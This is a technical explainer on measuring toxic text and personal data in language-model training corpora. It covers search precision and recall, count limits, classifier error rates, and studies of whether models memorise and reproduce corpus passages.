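None of these is a clear case of one person telling another to shut up, though the sayings come close. This is partly because pages that repeat the search phrase rank higher, and a page that keeps repeating an insult is often about the insult. Someone who actually uses the insult may do so only once in a long forum thread, which then ranks far down the list. A researcher who wants a fair estimate of precision therefore has to draw matches at random instead of using the top results.

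The team also searched a collection of educational pages for "vaccines cause autism". Of the top five phrase matches, only one, headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism", plainly supports the claim. The answer on another page to whether vaccines cause autism is "No", and a third page reports that a court rejected the idea. A fourth is a news agency's report on the court cases that a conspiracy website republished. A blocklist of web addresses could remove this page because of the site it appears on, even though the report doesn't endorse the theory.

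Another search used a derogatory word for people accused of identifying as transgender because it is fashionable. The fourth result was about an investment firm, because the index cuts off word endings and the insult without its ending is the same as the firm's name. Of the other four results, only one, from a dictionary that anyone can edit, uses the word as an insult. Two argue against using it, and one describes the views of people who use it.

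Academic papers also match often. Elazar and colleagues tested ten corpora with the ToxTrig word list and with a simple classifier that scored each sentence. They counted a document as toxic if it contained at least one listed offensive term, or at least one sentence that the classifier flagged:

| Corpus | Kind of text | Median length (tokens) | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages linked on Reddit | 634 | 13.8% | 16.5% |
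| C4 | Web pages | 227 | 0.01% | 5.75% |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 397 | 0.15% | 6.1% |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 423 | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| The Pile | Mixed | 361 | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| RedPajama | Mixed | 514 | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 4,538 | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 4,582 | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 10 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The Stack | Computer code | 430 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

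About 99% of the offensive terms in peS2o refer to no group, so few of the matches are slurs. Some matches probably come from quoted interviews and studies of online abuse, and others may have a technical meaning.

The length of peS2o's papers inflates its word-list figure and also distorts the classifier's results. If a sentence has about 25 tokens, a typical peS2o paper has about 180 sentences and a typical C4 page has nine. The classifier's percentages then correspond to roughly one flagged sentence in 1,800 for peS2o and one in 150 for C4. C4 therefore looks about twelve times as toxic as peS2o when measured by sentence, although peS2o looks almost twice as toxic when measured by document.

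### Counts that stop at 10,000

Altemir Marinas and colleagues report that the any-word search returned an average of 7,755 pages per term in German, 9,163 in French and 7,360 in Italian. These averages may understate how common the terms are, because they are all close to 10,000, Elasticsearch's default counting limit. Above that limit, according to Elastic's *The search API*, the program gives only a lower bound.

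The published averages show that this limit affected the results. An average of 7,755 matches over 53 terms adds up to only about 411,000 for the whole list. But the any-word search for "halt die Fresse" alone matches every German page that contains the common word "die". If 411,000 were the true total, at most that many pages in the 634 GB of German text could contain "die", and pages would have to average well over a megabyte. Pages in the team's test crawl average about 4 KB.

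For Swiss German, multiplying the averages by 53 gives a total of 11,131 matches for the any-word search and 1,131 for the phrase search, a difference of exactly 10,000. The two searches work identically for single words, and the list seems to contain only one phrase, "halt die Fresse". The any-word search for that phrase must therefore have reached the limit, while the phrase search found nothing.

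The averages for the three large languages therefore don't measure prevalence. A term on 10,001 pages and a term on ten million pages both count as 10,000, so comparing the German and French averages means little. The Swiss German phrase search is unaffected because its total is too small to reach that limit.

### Toxic text that doesn't match

The gap between the word list and the classifier is largest in C4, where the word list flags 0.01% of pages and the classifier flags 5.75%, though neither number is the true share of toxic pages.

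The word list finds few matches in C4 because C4's builders had already deleted pages with a similar list. Elazar and colleagues found only 47 swear words from ToxTrig's general category in C4's 154 billion tokens, compared with 3.55 million in OpenWebText, which is about a twentieth of the size. The 0.01% figure therefore mostly measures how much the two lists overlap. They overlap less on slurs and other possibly offensive words for minorities, of which 158,000 remained. The English part of mC4, a multilingual corpus, shows a similar gap, which suggests that it was also filtered with a word list, although Elazar and colleagues name C4 as the only one of the ten corpora with such a filter.

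The 5.75% comes from a classifier trained on about 200,000 examples, mostly short comments and posts from Wikipedia and Twitter. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it detected subtle toxicity that the word list missed. This may be partly true, but they don't report how many of its flags were correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 150 harmless sentences, a page of nine such sentences would have a 5.8% chance of being flagged, so errors alone could account for the entire figure. The 2.1% that Mendu and colleagues found in C4 doesn't show which explanation is right, because they used a different definition, which includes health misinformation and dangerous diet advice.

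Some kinds of abuse are particularly likely to escape a search:

- **Innuendo.** Suppose somebody posts "There goes the neighbourhood" under a photograph of a family moving in. The insult depends on the photograph, which isn't in a text corpus. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective API also systematically misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge.
- **Coded terms.** Neo-Nazis use "88" to mean "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A list that leaves out "88" misses this, but a list that includes it matches bus routes, prices and most pages about pianos, which have 88 keys. Codes also change, so a list that worked five years ago may miss current ones.
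- **Unexpected spellings.** People needn't be trying to evade a pattern to write something it doesn't allow for. The phone-number pattern from *What's in My Big Data?* misses numbers in the form +1-617-555-0123, because it expects the area code to come first.
- **Languages with short lists.** The search for Italian abuse used 24 terms. It also used an English stemmer, which doesn't recognise Italian plurals, so a search for "idiota" misses "idioti" unless it allows for small differences in spelling.

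Zero matches can also mean that a corpus is too small. If we subtract the German totals in the same way as the Swiss German ones, "halt die Fresse" seems to appear on 1,269 German pages. The Swiss German text is about 5,600 times smaller, so at the same rate we would expect the phrase on only 0.2 pages. Finding none is therefore no evidence that the Swiss German text is less toxic, especially since Swiss German has its own way of saying it.

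### Correcting a count by hand

For personal data, Elazar and colleagues did check their matches. They ran their patterns over each corpus, took up to 100 matches of each kind from a random 100,000 documents, and decided by hand how many were real. Multiplying the number of matches by this precision gives an estimate of the real cases:

| Corpus and pattern | Matches | Precision | Estimated real cases |
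|---|---|---|---|
| C4, email addresses | 7.7 million | 99% | 7.6 million |
| C4, phone numbers | 21.4 million | 92% | 19.7 million |
| mC4-en, phone numbers | 6.2 billion | 66% | 4.1 billion |
| The Stack, phone numbers | 505 million | 9% | 45 million |
| LAION-2B-en, phone numbers | 14.7 million | 7% | 1.0 million |

The same phone number pattern is right for 92% of its matches in C4 but only 7% in LAION's image captions, which contain many ten-digit product and property numbers. Applying C4's precision to LAION would have raised the estimate from one million phone numbers to over 13 million. Precision has to be measured separately for each corpus, and preferably for each kind of text within it.

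A sample of 100 is enough to show that most phone-number matches in LAION are wrong, but it is too small to estimate the number of real phone numbers precisely. If 7 of the 100 matches are right, the true precision could plausibly be from about 3.4% to 13.7%, or between 0.5 and 2 million real phone numbers.

Some of the samples were much smaller. The estimate for phone numbers in S2ORC, a corpus of academic papers, uses a precision of 100% because the team checked only one match and it was real. The sample for IP addresses in S2ORC contained no matches, so the number of real addresses was unknown. The team nevertheless entered a precision of 0%, which turned 373,095 matches into an estimate of zero IP addresses.

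Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, repeated the exercise on The Pile with improved patterns of their own. These are the two sets of results:

| Kind of data | Matches, Elazar | Real, Elazar | Matches, Subramani | Real, Subramani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 46.2 million | 19.9 million | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 8.5 million | 4.1 million | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
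| Phone numbers | 58.5 million | 38.0 million | 1.3 million | 0.3 million |

The estimates agree well for IP addresses and reasonably well for email addresses, but they differ by a factor of more than 130 for phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues found almost no real phone numbers in a sample of the older phone pattern's matches, whereas Elazar and colleagues had estimated that 65% of its matches were real.

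The sampling method may explain some of this. Subramani and colleagues sampled separately from five groups of sources, such as academic text and web text. If each group counted equally, groups full of long numbers would have lowered the average, even if most matches came from other groups.

But sampling can't explain the whole gap. The newer pattern matched only 1.3 million strings, so if The Pile had 38 million phone numbers in this format, the pattern would have missed at least 96% of them. It rejects some real numbers, but probably not that many, so the estimate of 38 million seems far too high. The estimate of 0.3 million may be too low, since neither team measured recall.

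### Why most flags can be wrong

If toxic pages are rare, a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of clean pages can still be wrong about most of the pages it flags. In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 pages, 2% of them toxic, a detector that catches 70% of the toxic pages and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones would flag 1,400 toxic pages and 2,940 clean ones. About two-thirds of its matches would be wrong, and it would miss 600 toxic pages.

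1. There are 2,000 toxic pages, and the detector catches 1,400.
2. There are 98,000 clean pages, and it wrongly flags 2,940.
3. It flags 4,340 pages in all, of which 1,400, or about 32%, are toxic.

In general, if a share *π* of pages is toxic, the detector catches a share *r* of toxic pages and it wrongly flags a share *f* of clean pages, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and clean pages, the same detector would have a precision of 96%. Test sets often contain far more toxic text than the web does, because otherwise people would have to label thousands of harmless pages to find a few toxic ones. Perspective API's scores have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them against a set that was half toxic and half clean, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of web pages with that score are toxic.

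In this example, reducing false flags raises precision more than catching more toxic pages does. Precision would be 40% if the detector caught every toxic page but still flagged 3% of clean ones, and 74% if it still caught 70% of toxic pages but flagged only 0.5% of clean ones.

The detector flags 4.34% of the corpus, more than twice the true share. If we know both error rates, we can correct for this:

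*π* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.0434 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03) = 0.02.

The correction is very sensitive to *f*. If we assume that the detector wrongly flags 2% of clean pages, we estimate that 3.4% of the corpus is toxic, but the estimate falls to 0.5% if we assume that it wrongly flags 4%. An estimate for web pages could therefore be far off if it uses a value of *f* measured on tweets.

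### Estimating recall

Checking matches gives only precision. To estimate recall, we also have to look for toxic text among the pages that didn't match.

In the invented corpus, 95,660 pages weren't flagged, and 600 of them are toxic. Suppose we draw 1,000 of the unflagged pages at random, read them and find six toxic ones. That is 0.6%, so we estimate that the detector missed about 574 toxic pages. We also know from checking the flagged pages that it caught 1,400. The estimated recall is 1,400 / (1,400 + 574), or 71%, close to the true 70%.

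This estimate is very uncertain, however, because it depends on just six toxic pages. The true rate among the unflagged pages could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.3%, which would put recall anywhere from 53% to 84%. Even if a random sample of *n* pages contains no toxic ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, as a rule of thumb. For a sample of 1,000 pages, that is 0.3%, or almost 300 missed pages among all the unflagged ones.

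We can improve the estimate by using another detector to sort the unflagged pages into suspicious and unsuspicious groups, then reading a larger share of the suspicious group. We then multiply the share of missed pages we find in each group by the group's size. We still have to read some unsuspicious pages, because that group is so large that even a very low rate of misses can add up to many pages.

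Mendu and colleagues used a broad prompt to find candidates for their test set. It had caught all of the roughly 200 harmful pages they had collected earlier. But they had found those pages by searching for the topics in their definition, so the prompt might still miss pages whose subject is too well hidden for a search engine to find.

Comparing two detectors takes less work. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 toxic pages, of which a word list finds 1,400 and a classifier finds 1,200, with 1,000 found by both. The classifier found 1,000 of the word list's 1,400 pages, or 71%. If it found the same share of all toxic pages, its 1,200 pages would imply a total of 1,680. This estimate is too low because both detectors find swear words more reliably than innuendo, so the classifier finds a larger share of the word list's pages than of the other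 toxic pages.

### Looking at the surrounding text

Subramani and colleagues extended the rule that discards matches near "ISBN" and similar labels. They reject a phone number or IP address if the 20 characters before it contain any of 22 strings, including "isbn", "patent", "tracking" and "claim". They also require at least a tenth of the 50 characters before the match to be letters, which removes many tables of numbers. For phone numbers, they also check that the area code exists and that no digit follows the number.

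With these changes, precision for phone numbers rose from almost zero to about 30%. It is unclear how much of this came from the context rules. For IP addresses, the main changes were the context rules and an additional pattern for the newer address format, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Like the older rule, these rules reject some real phone numbers, such as an insurance company's "Claims: 617-555-0123". They probably also reject "Shipping: 617-555-0123", because "shipping" contains "pin".

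A rule for finding abuse might ignore an insult if "said" or a quotation mark appears nearby. It would correctly skip the newspaper report about the football coach, but it would also miss "I said it before, you're an idiot."

### Checking the sense of a word

A program can also try to work out which meaning a word has, a task called word-sense disambiguation. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for 97 words that describe groups of people, such as "Asian" and "blind". A simple search for these words also finds phrases that don't describe people, such as "Asian cuisine" and "blind date".

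The method works as follows:

1. The team wrote a short definition for each word, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity".
2. It took 1,000 sentences containing each word from Common Crawl, and a large language model judged whether the word had that meaning in each one.
3. It used these judgments to train a much smaller model, which is cheap enough to run on a large corpus.

The two models agreed moderately well, with an average kappa of 0.59. Kappa is 0 if two judges agree no more often than by chance, and 1 if they always agree. If a word has the defined meaning in half of the sentences, a kappa of 0.59 means that the models agree on about 80% of the sentences. On a few words, human judges agreed with each other and with the models about as well (0.56 to 0.70). Udagawa and colleagues fairly describe this as near-human performance, but the human scores also mean that people often disagree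 about what a word means in a sentence.

Disambiguation would remove the investment firm from the results for the derogatory word, but it would keep the page that says nobody should use the word, because the word has the same meaning there. To distinguish that page from one that uses the word as an insult, the program must also judge what the writer thinks.

Udagawa and colleagues attempt something similar with a second model that classifies sentences by whether they present a group positively, neutrally or negatively. It gives a neutral label to a sentence saying that not every white person is racist, but a negative label to a report that three white men made racist comments while attacking somebody. The negative label is a reasonable description of how the men come across, but using it to detect toxic text would repeat the familiar mistake of treating a news report as abuse.

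### Adding a classifier

A more general approach is to search with a word list or pattern and then let a classifier judge the matches. One candidate is HarmFormer, which Mendu and colleagues trained on about 250,000 web pages that GPT-4o had labelled as safe, topical or toxic. With 149 million parameters, it is tiny compared with GPT-4o, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. These are its results for toxic pages:

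| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activity | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Toxic in any way | 0.88 | 0.81 |

HarmFormer is good at finding pornography but misses more than half of the pages that promote hate or violence. Most of its false flags are news reports, a weakness it shares with GPT-4o.

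The figures also measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. On pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. If HarmFormer finds 81% of the toxic pages that GPT-4o finds, it finds about 64% of those the experts would, plus any it catches that GPT-4o misses. HarmFormer's precision would be lower in a real corpus than in the table, because the team left out many safe pages when it put together the data.

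Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools, of which 522 were toxic. Its recall was 0.84, but its precision fell to 0.64 because it flagged about 21% of the harmless texts. Perspective API flagged only about 5% of the harmless texts (precision 0.82) but missed nearly half of the toxic ones (recall 0.55). HarmFormer would be useless for searching a corpus if it flagged 21% of clean web pages, but ordinary web pages are probably easier to classify than these texts.

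A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Recall on the expert-labelled pages fell from 79% to 3% when the team gave its GPT-4o prompt to a smaller model derived from DeepSeek's R1.

Running a classifier on the pages a word list flags can raise precision, but it lowers recall. In the invented corpus, 1,400 of the 4,340 flagged pages were toxic. If the classifier keeps 81% of the toxic pages and rejects 90% of the clean ones, 1,134 toxic pages and 294 clean ones remain, so precision rises from 32% to 79%. The classifier has to read only about 4% of the corpus, which saves a lot of computing time. But recall falls from 70% to 57%, because the classifier can only remove pages from the list. For hate speech, where HarmFormer's recall is 44%, the combination would find just 31% of the toxic pages.

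The classifier may also reject fewer than the assumed 90% of false matches, because these are often news reports quoting abuse, which HarmFormer tends to misclassify. If it rejected only half of the false matches, precision would be 44%.

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026 but will close soon, and Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so it missed abuse further down a web page unless the user split the page into pieces.

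Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored the sentences in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic sentences fell by 49%. A researcher who compared an old corpus's original scores with a newer corpus's scores could therefore have mistaken a change in the model for a drop in toxic text on the web. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that people can still compare its replacements with it after the service closes.

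## Does finding a passage in the corpus mean that a model has memorised it?

No, a match shows only that the model could have learned from the passage. Most passages in a corpus occur only once or a few times, and models rarely reproduce such passages word for word. Whether a model can reproduce a particular passage depends mainly on the number of copies in the corpus, the size of the model and the length of the prompt, and the only way to find out is to test the model.

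### The continuation test in practice

The usual test for memorisation is whether a model, prompted with a passage from the corpus, continues it word for word. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues ran this test on the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were all trained on The Pile. They tested samples because testing the whole corpus on the largest model would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years.

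A random sample would have contained almost no passages with hundreds of copies, so for most experiments the team chose 1,000 passages for each combination of length and number of copies. Passages in one group had 6 to 8 copies each, for example, and those in another had 724 to 861. Because this sample over-represents heavily copied passages, the percentages below are much higher than the share of The Pile that the models had memorised.

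- **Copies.** The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. The share they reproduced rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 8 copies to 80 helped about as much as going from 80 to 800.
- **Model size.** A model ten times as large reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

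If a model fails to reproduce a passage, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't memorised it, because a different prompt might work. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from GPT-2. The model correctly continued with the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", but got 799 digits right when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

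The test also counts only the continuation that follows the prompt at one particular place in the training data. If a spam template has two common endings and the model produces the other one, the test records a failure even though that ending is also training text. When the 2022 team accepted any output that occurred anywhere in The Pile, they found considerably more memorisation, but the search took too much computation to use throughout.

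### What later research changed

Researchers still accept these three factors. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists all three, and *ParaPO* (2025) adds a fourth, the kind of task, because models reproduce more training text in factual tasks than in reasoning tasks.

In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces a passage because the passage was repeated or for some other reason. A famous quotation has many copies, but it may also be easy to predict because it is short and simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting passages into a corpus. They randomly assigned each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and removed documents that already contained matching text. They then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions.

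The models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus. A raw count therefore means little without the size of the corpus. For example, a passage that appears 256 times is five times as frequent in a corpus of 100 billion tokens as in one of 500 billion.

Memorisation also depends on when the model sees a passage. In six further models, Wei and colleagues inserted passages during different phases of training and found that a model can forget a passage it saw early on if no more copies follow. Such forgetting does little to prevent memorisation in an ordinary training run, because developers shuffle the documents and copies of a common passage appear throughout.

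Near-copies of a passage also contribute to its memorisation. For *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, put them into books, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on those books. Some passages appeared ten times unchanged, while others appeared once unchanged and nine times with a few tokens replaced.

They measured memorisation with a membership inference test, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether a passage was in its training data. The score below is the probability that the test rates a passage from the training data as more likely to have been in it than a passage from outside, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

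| What the model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, nine of them with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, nine of them with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

The nine altered copies, with four tokens replaced, gave about 90% as much improvement as nine exact copies. A search for the exact passage would have found only one copy. The experiment doesn't show that the model could write the passages out, because recognising text is easier than reproducing it.

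Such near-copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they collected from The Pile had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. For 10% of passages, there were as many near-copies as exact ones. Some of the memorisation attributed to exact copies in the 2022 experiments may therefore come from uncounted near-copies.

### Which toxic passages are likely candidates

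Suppose a forum post calls a baker an idiot in a sentence that nobody has written before or since. A model's training data will contain the word "idiot" millions of times, but the model will train on this sentence only once per pass through the corpus. It is unlikely to reproduce the sentence, although it may well learn to insult bakers.

The insult alone is too short to be a useful test of memorisation. If a German model completes "halt die" with "Fresse", it has learned a common phrase that need not come from any particular page.

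A model is much more likely to have memorised text that people or programs copy. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common document in OSCAR, a notice telling visitors to register before they log in, appears 1.79 million times. Pornographic spam is often copied too, and so are abusive posts that people paste into many threads.

A template can also make a passage easier for a model to memorise, even when the details change. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 recovered many lists of headlines from one American news site. Most had the same layout, with vertical bars between headlines, "MORE" at the end of the list, and the word "ADVERTISEMENT". Spam that changes only the product name from page to page has a similar structure.

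A single document can also contain many copies of the same text. Carlini and colleagues found a page in GPT-2's training data that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the text that came before the links and generated 10,000 continuations with each. Of the links they report, the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced all ten that occurred at least 33 times but none of the three that occurred 8 or 17 times. The medium model produced four of the links. The smallest produced none, and when it was also given the first six characters of each link, it produced only the one that occurred 359 times.

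A search that counts documents would have reported one match for each of these links. Such a count can miss repetition in forum threads and email chains, where each reply often quotes the message before it. In one set of leaked emails, a link appeared dozens of times because replies quoted it, although somebody had sent it only once. An insult in a thread can be repeated in the same way, and deduplication that compares only whole documents will leave all the copies in place.

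Chat logs repeat text in this way because the program prints a username at the start of every message. Repetition within a page also explains why *Beyond Disclosure* can list both rare and repeated sequences among those that models tend to memorise. A username may appear nowhere else on the web and still occur hundreds of times in one log.

The figure of 33 copies is not a general threshold. GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times, so it was trained on a link with 33 copies about 400 times. Its corpus was also tiny by current standards. A link would need about 60,000 copies to be equally frequent in FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A current model probably needs fewer than that to memorise a link, since current models are much larger and larger models memorise more.

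### From a match to a verdict

To find out whether a model has memorised a toxic passage that a search has found, a researcher can go through the following steps:

1. **Take enough text.** A test with a 50-token continuation needs at least 50 tokens of the passage and some text before it.
2. **Count the copies.** The count should include repeats within a document and near-copies. To compare two corpora, divide it by the number of tokens in each.
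3. **Test the model.** Give it prompts of several lengths and check for an exact continuation. The model should be one that the researcher is entitled to test, such as an open model running on the researcher's own computer, and its training corpus should be public.
4. **Test a comparison model.** Give the same prompts to a model of similar size that didn't learn from the passage.

The last step is necessary because a model can complete some passages without having memorised them. Carlini and colleagues gave their prompts from The Pile to GPT-2, which was trained on WebText instead. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-Neo therefore completed at least about 34% of the passages when GPT-2 couldn't.

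Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. But some may have been memorised text, because The Pile includes web pages from a re-creation of WebText. If so, the share of passages that a model can complete by guessing is below 6%.

Comparing the two models can be inconclusive for a single passage. If both complete a threat word for word, the threat may be a set phrase, or both corpora may contain it. If only the model trained on the threat completes it, memorisation is the more likely explanation, especially if the passage contains something unpredictable, such as an invented username.

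The best test compares two models whose training data differ only in whether they include the passage. The *Hubble* models allow this comparison for the inserted passages. For text that was already in a corpus, it requires deleting the text and retraining the model.

### When a model completes text that was deleted

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran that experiment:

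1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the selection of educational pages from FineWeb.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 different passages.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the corpus.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

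The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages, or roughly 60,000. The share was similar for models with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The team then repeated the experiment with stricter filters. They deleted any 50-token stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages, rather than only stretches where all 50 tokens matched. The new models completed fewer passages as the filter got stricter, down to about 1% with runs of 5 tokens.

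Liu and colleagues found three explanations:

- **Near-copies.** One surviving passage was a version of the US Declaration of Independence with the words "all men (and women)". Deleting this version leaves the many copies without "(and women)" in the corpus. The team searched for text similar to a few surviving passages that they had picked at random, and found near-copies of every one.
- **Shorter overlaps.** The corpus can contain pieces of a passage in different places. A filter that looks for long runs leaves the pieces alone, and the model can learn the passage from them.
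- **Predictable patterns.** Some passages were lists of consecutive months, bulk discounts that rose in regular steps, or Roman numerals. A model can continue these without having seen the particular list.

After exact deletion, many of the surviving passages were famous quotations and similar text that the model could still learn from near-copies. After the stricter 5-token filter, most were patterns. Three checks supported this. In one, the original GPT-2, which had been trained on different data, tried to complete the surviving passages and succeeded more often with those that had survived the stricter filters. The team found no case in which a model produced a deleted passage without similar text or a pattern to follow.

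The large number of near-copies is unsurprising, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl. The result might be lower for a more thoroughly deduplicated corpus. It might also be lower with a stricter test, since 25 tokens are easier to guess than the 50 that Carlini and colleagues required.

The experiment also supports the continuation test to some extent. Deleting the exact copies stopped the model from completing about 60% of the passages, so most of the completions depended on those copies. But a correct continuation doesn't prove that the corpus contains that exact passage.

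Whether a corpus contains a passage can depend on how long a match the search requires. Suppose two versions of an abusive 50-token post differ only in the 26th token, which is "idiot" in the first and "moron" in the second. They share runs of 25 and 24 tokens. If a corpus contains only the second version, a search that requires all 50 tokens to match will not find the first, but one that requires a run of 20 will count it as present. A search that requires only five will count almost any English passage as present, because phrases such as "at the end of the" are so common. Developers use different lengths when they check for test questions in training data. Meta used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3, and OpenAI used runs of 50 characters for GPT-4.

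Liu and colleagues also tried to teach models passages without ever showing them the intact text. They chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. Some versions had tokens replaced with random ones, and others had random capitals. After a little further training on the damaged versions, models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters could often reproduce the original almost perfectly. Even the smallest model could still do this when half the tokens had been replaced.

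An exact search of the damaged text would have found no copy of the original. A search that ignored capitals would have found the versions with random capitals, but not those with random tokens. Liu and colleagues made this data on purpose and found nothing comparable in ordinary web text. The experiment matters more for planted text, which its authors may want to hide from a search.

### From a model's output back to the corpus

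A search can also start from something a model has written. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, highlights phrases in a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose full training data is public. For the largest, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works. (This is Jiacheng Liu, who also built infini-gram, and not the Ken Liu of the retraining experiment.)

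1. The program finds the longest matching phrase that starts at each point in the answer. It drops phrases that lie inside longer ones. A phrase can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps the phrases that are least likely to occur by chance, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each phrase, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping phrases and repeated documents.
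5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation, using the BM25 formula.

An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible phrases, but the first step needs only one lookup for each starting point, because infini-gram has a sorted list of everything in the corpus. Suppose the answer includes "you complete idiot of a baker", which the corpus doesn't contain. The program looks up where the phrase would be in the list and finds "you complete idiot of a man" next to that position. The longest match is therefore "you complete idiot of a". The program processes an average answer in about four and a half seconds.

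In the second step, the program scores each phrase by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. A phrase of three rare tokens, each making up 1 in 100,000 tokens of the corpus, scores 10⁻¹⁵. A phrase of eight common tokens, each making up 1 in 50, scores about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The program ranks lower scores first, so the short phrase of rare tokens ranks above the longer one. Liu and colleagues first tried ranking phrases by length alone, but the documents found that way were less relevant.

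In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the top document OLMoTrace returned to be relevant in 63% of cases. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which OLMoTrace found in Hobbit fan fiction. The model may have learned the phrase from that page, from other pages, or from none in particular. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of what the model wrote, or as evidence that it is true.

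If a model produces an insult, OLMoTrace may find a forum post that contains the same words, and its developers acknowledge that it could make toxic training text easier to find. But to show that the post caused the insult, somebody would have to retrain the model without the post and its near-copies. Matches also cannot cross line breaks, so a copied chat log would appear as many short matches, most of them well below the 50 tokens used in the usual memorisation test.

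Small changes to a copied passage can hide its true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name broke the match into shorter pieces, which also occurred in many unrelated files. Copied abuse aimed at a new target would cause the same problem if the target's name occurred in every sentence.

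### The case of two chat logs

One result of the attack on GPT-2 seems to connect abusive text in a corpus with a model's output. The researchers generated 600,000 text samples and inspected 1,800 that were unusually predictable to the model. With help from OpenAI, they confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. One memorised item was the usernames of six people in a conversation on IRC, an old system of online chat rooms. The conversation appeared in exactly one training document.

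*Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes a conversation about transgender rights that GPT-2 generated between two real users. Their usernames appeared in only two places on the web, both private chat logs leaked during GamerGate, a harassment campaign that began in 2014.

Wallace and colleagues call the conversation fictitious. GPT-2 had memorised the usernames, and probably the layout of the log, but it attributed words to these people that they hadn't written. Searching the corpus for the usernames would find the log, but searching for the conversation would find nothing.

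Elazar and colleagues also found an abusive chat log in OpenWebText, the public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. They found it by accident while searching for email addresses. Their pattern matched an IRC command that moderators use to ban everyone who connects from a particular address, because the command contains an "@" followed by a name with dots in it. In the log, a user named after Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer shot dead in 2012, removes a user named after a white supremacist slogan. Elazar and colleagues masked most of the chat room's name because it is offensive.

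None of these sources shows that GPT-2 learned from this log. Elazar and colleagues don't connect their match with GPT-2's output, and they note that GPT-2 wasn't trained on this exact corpus. Gehman and colleagues could give only a lower bound for how much OpenWebText overlaps with GPT-2's original training data. Both pieces of text are unpleasant and come from IRC, but many chat logs fit that description. The log with six usernames may not even be the one behind the fictitious conversation.

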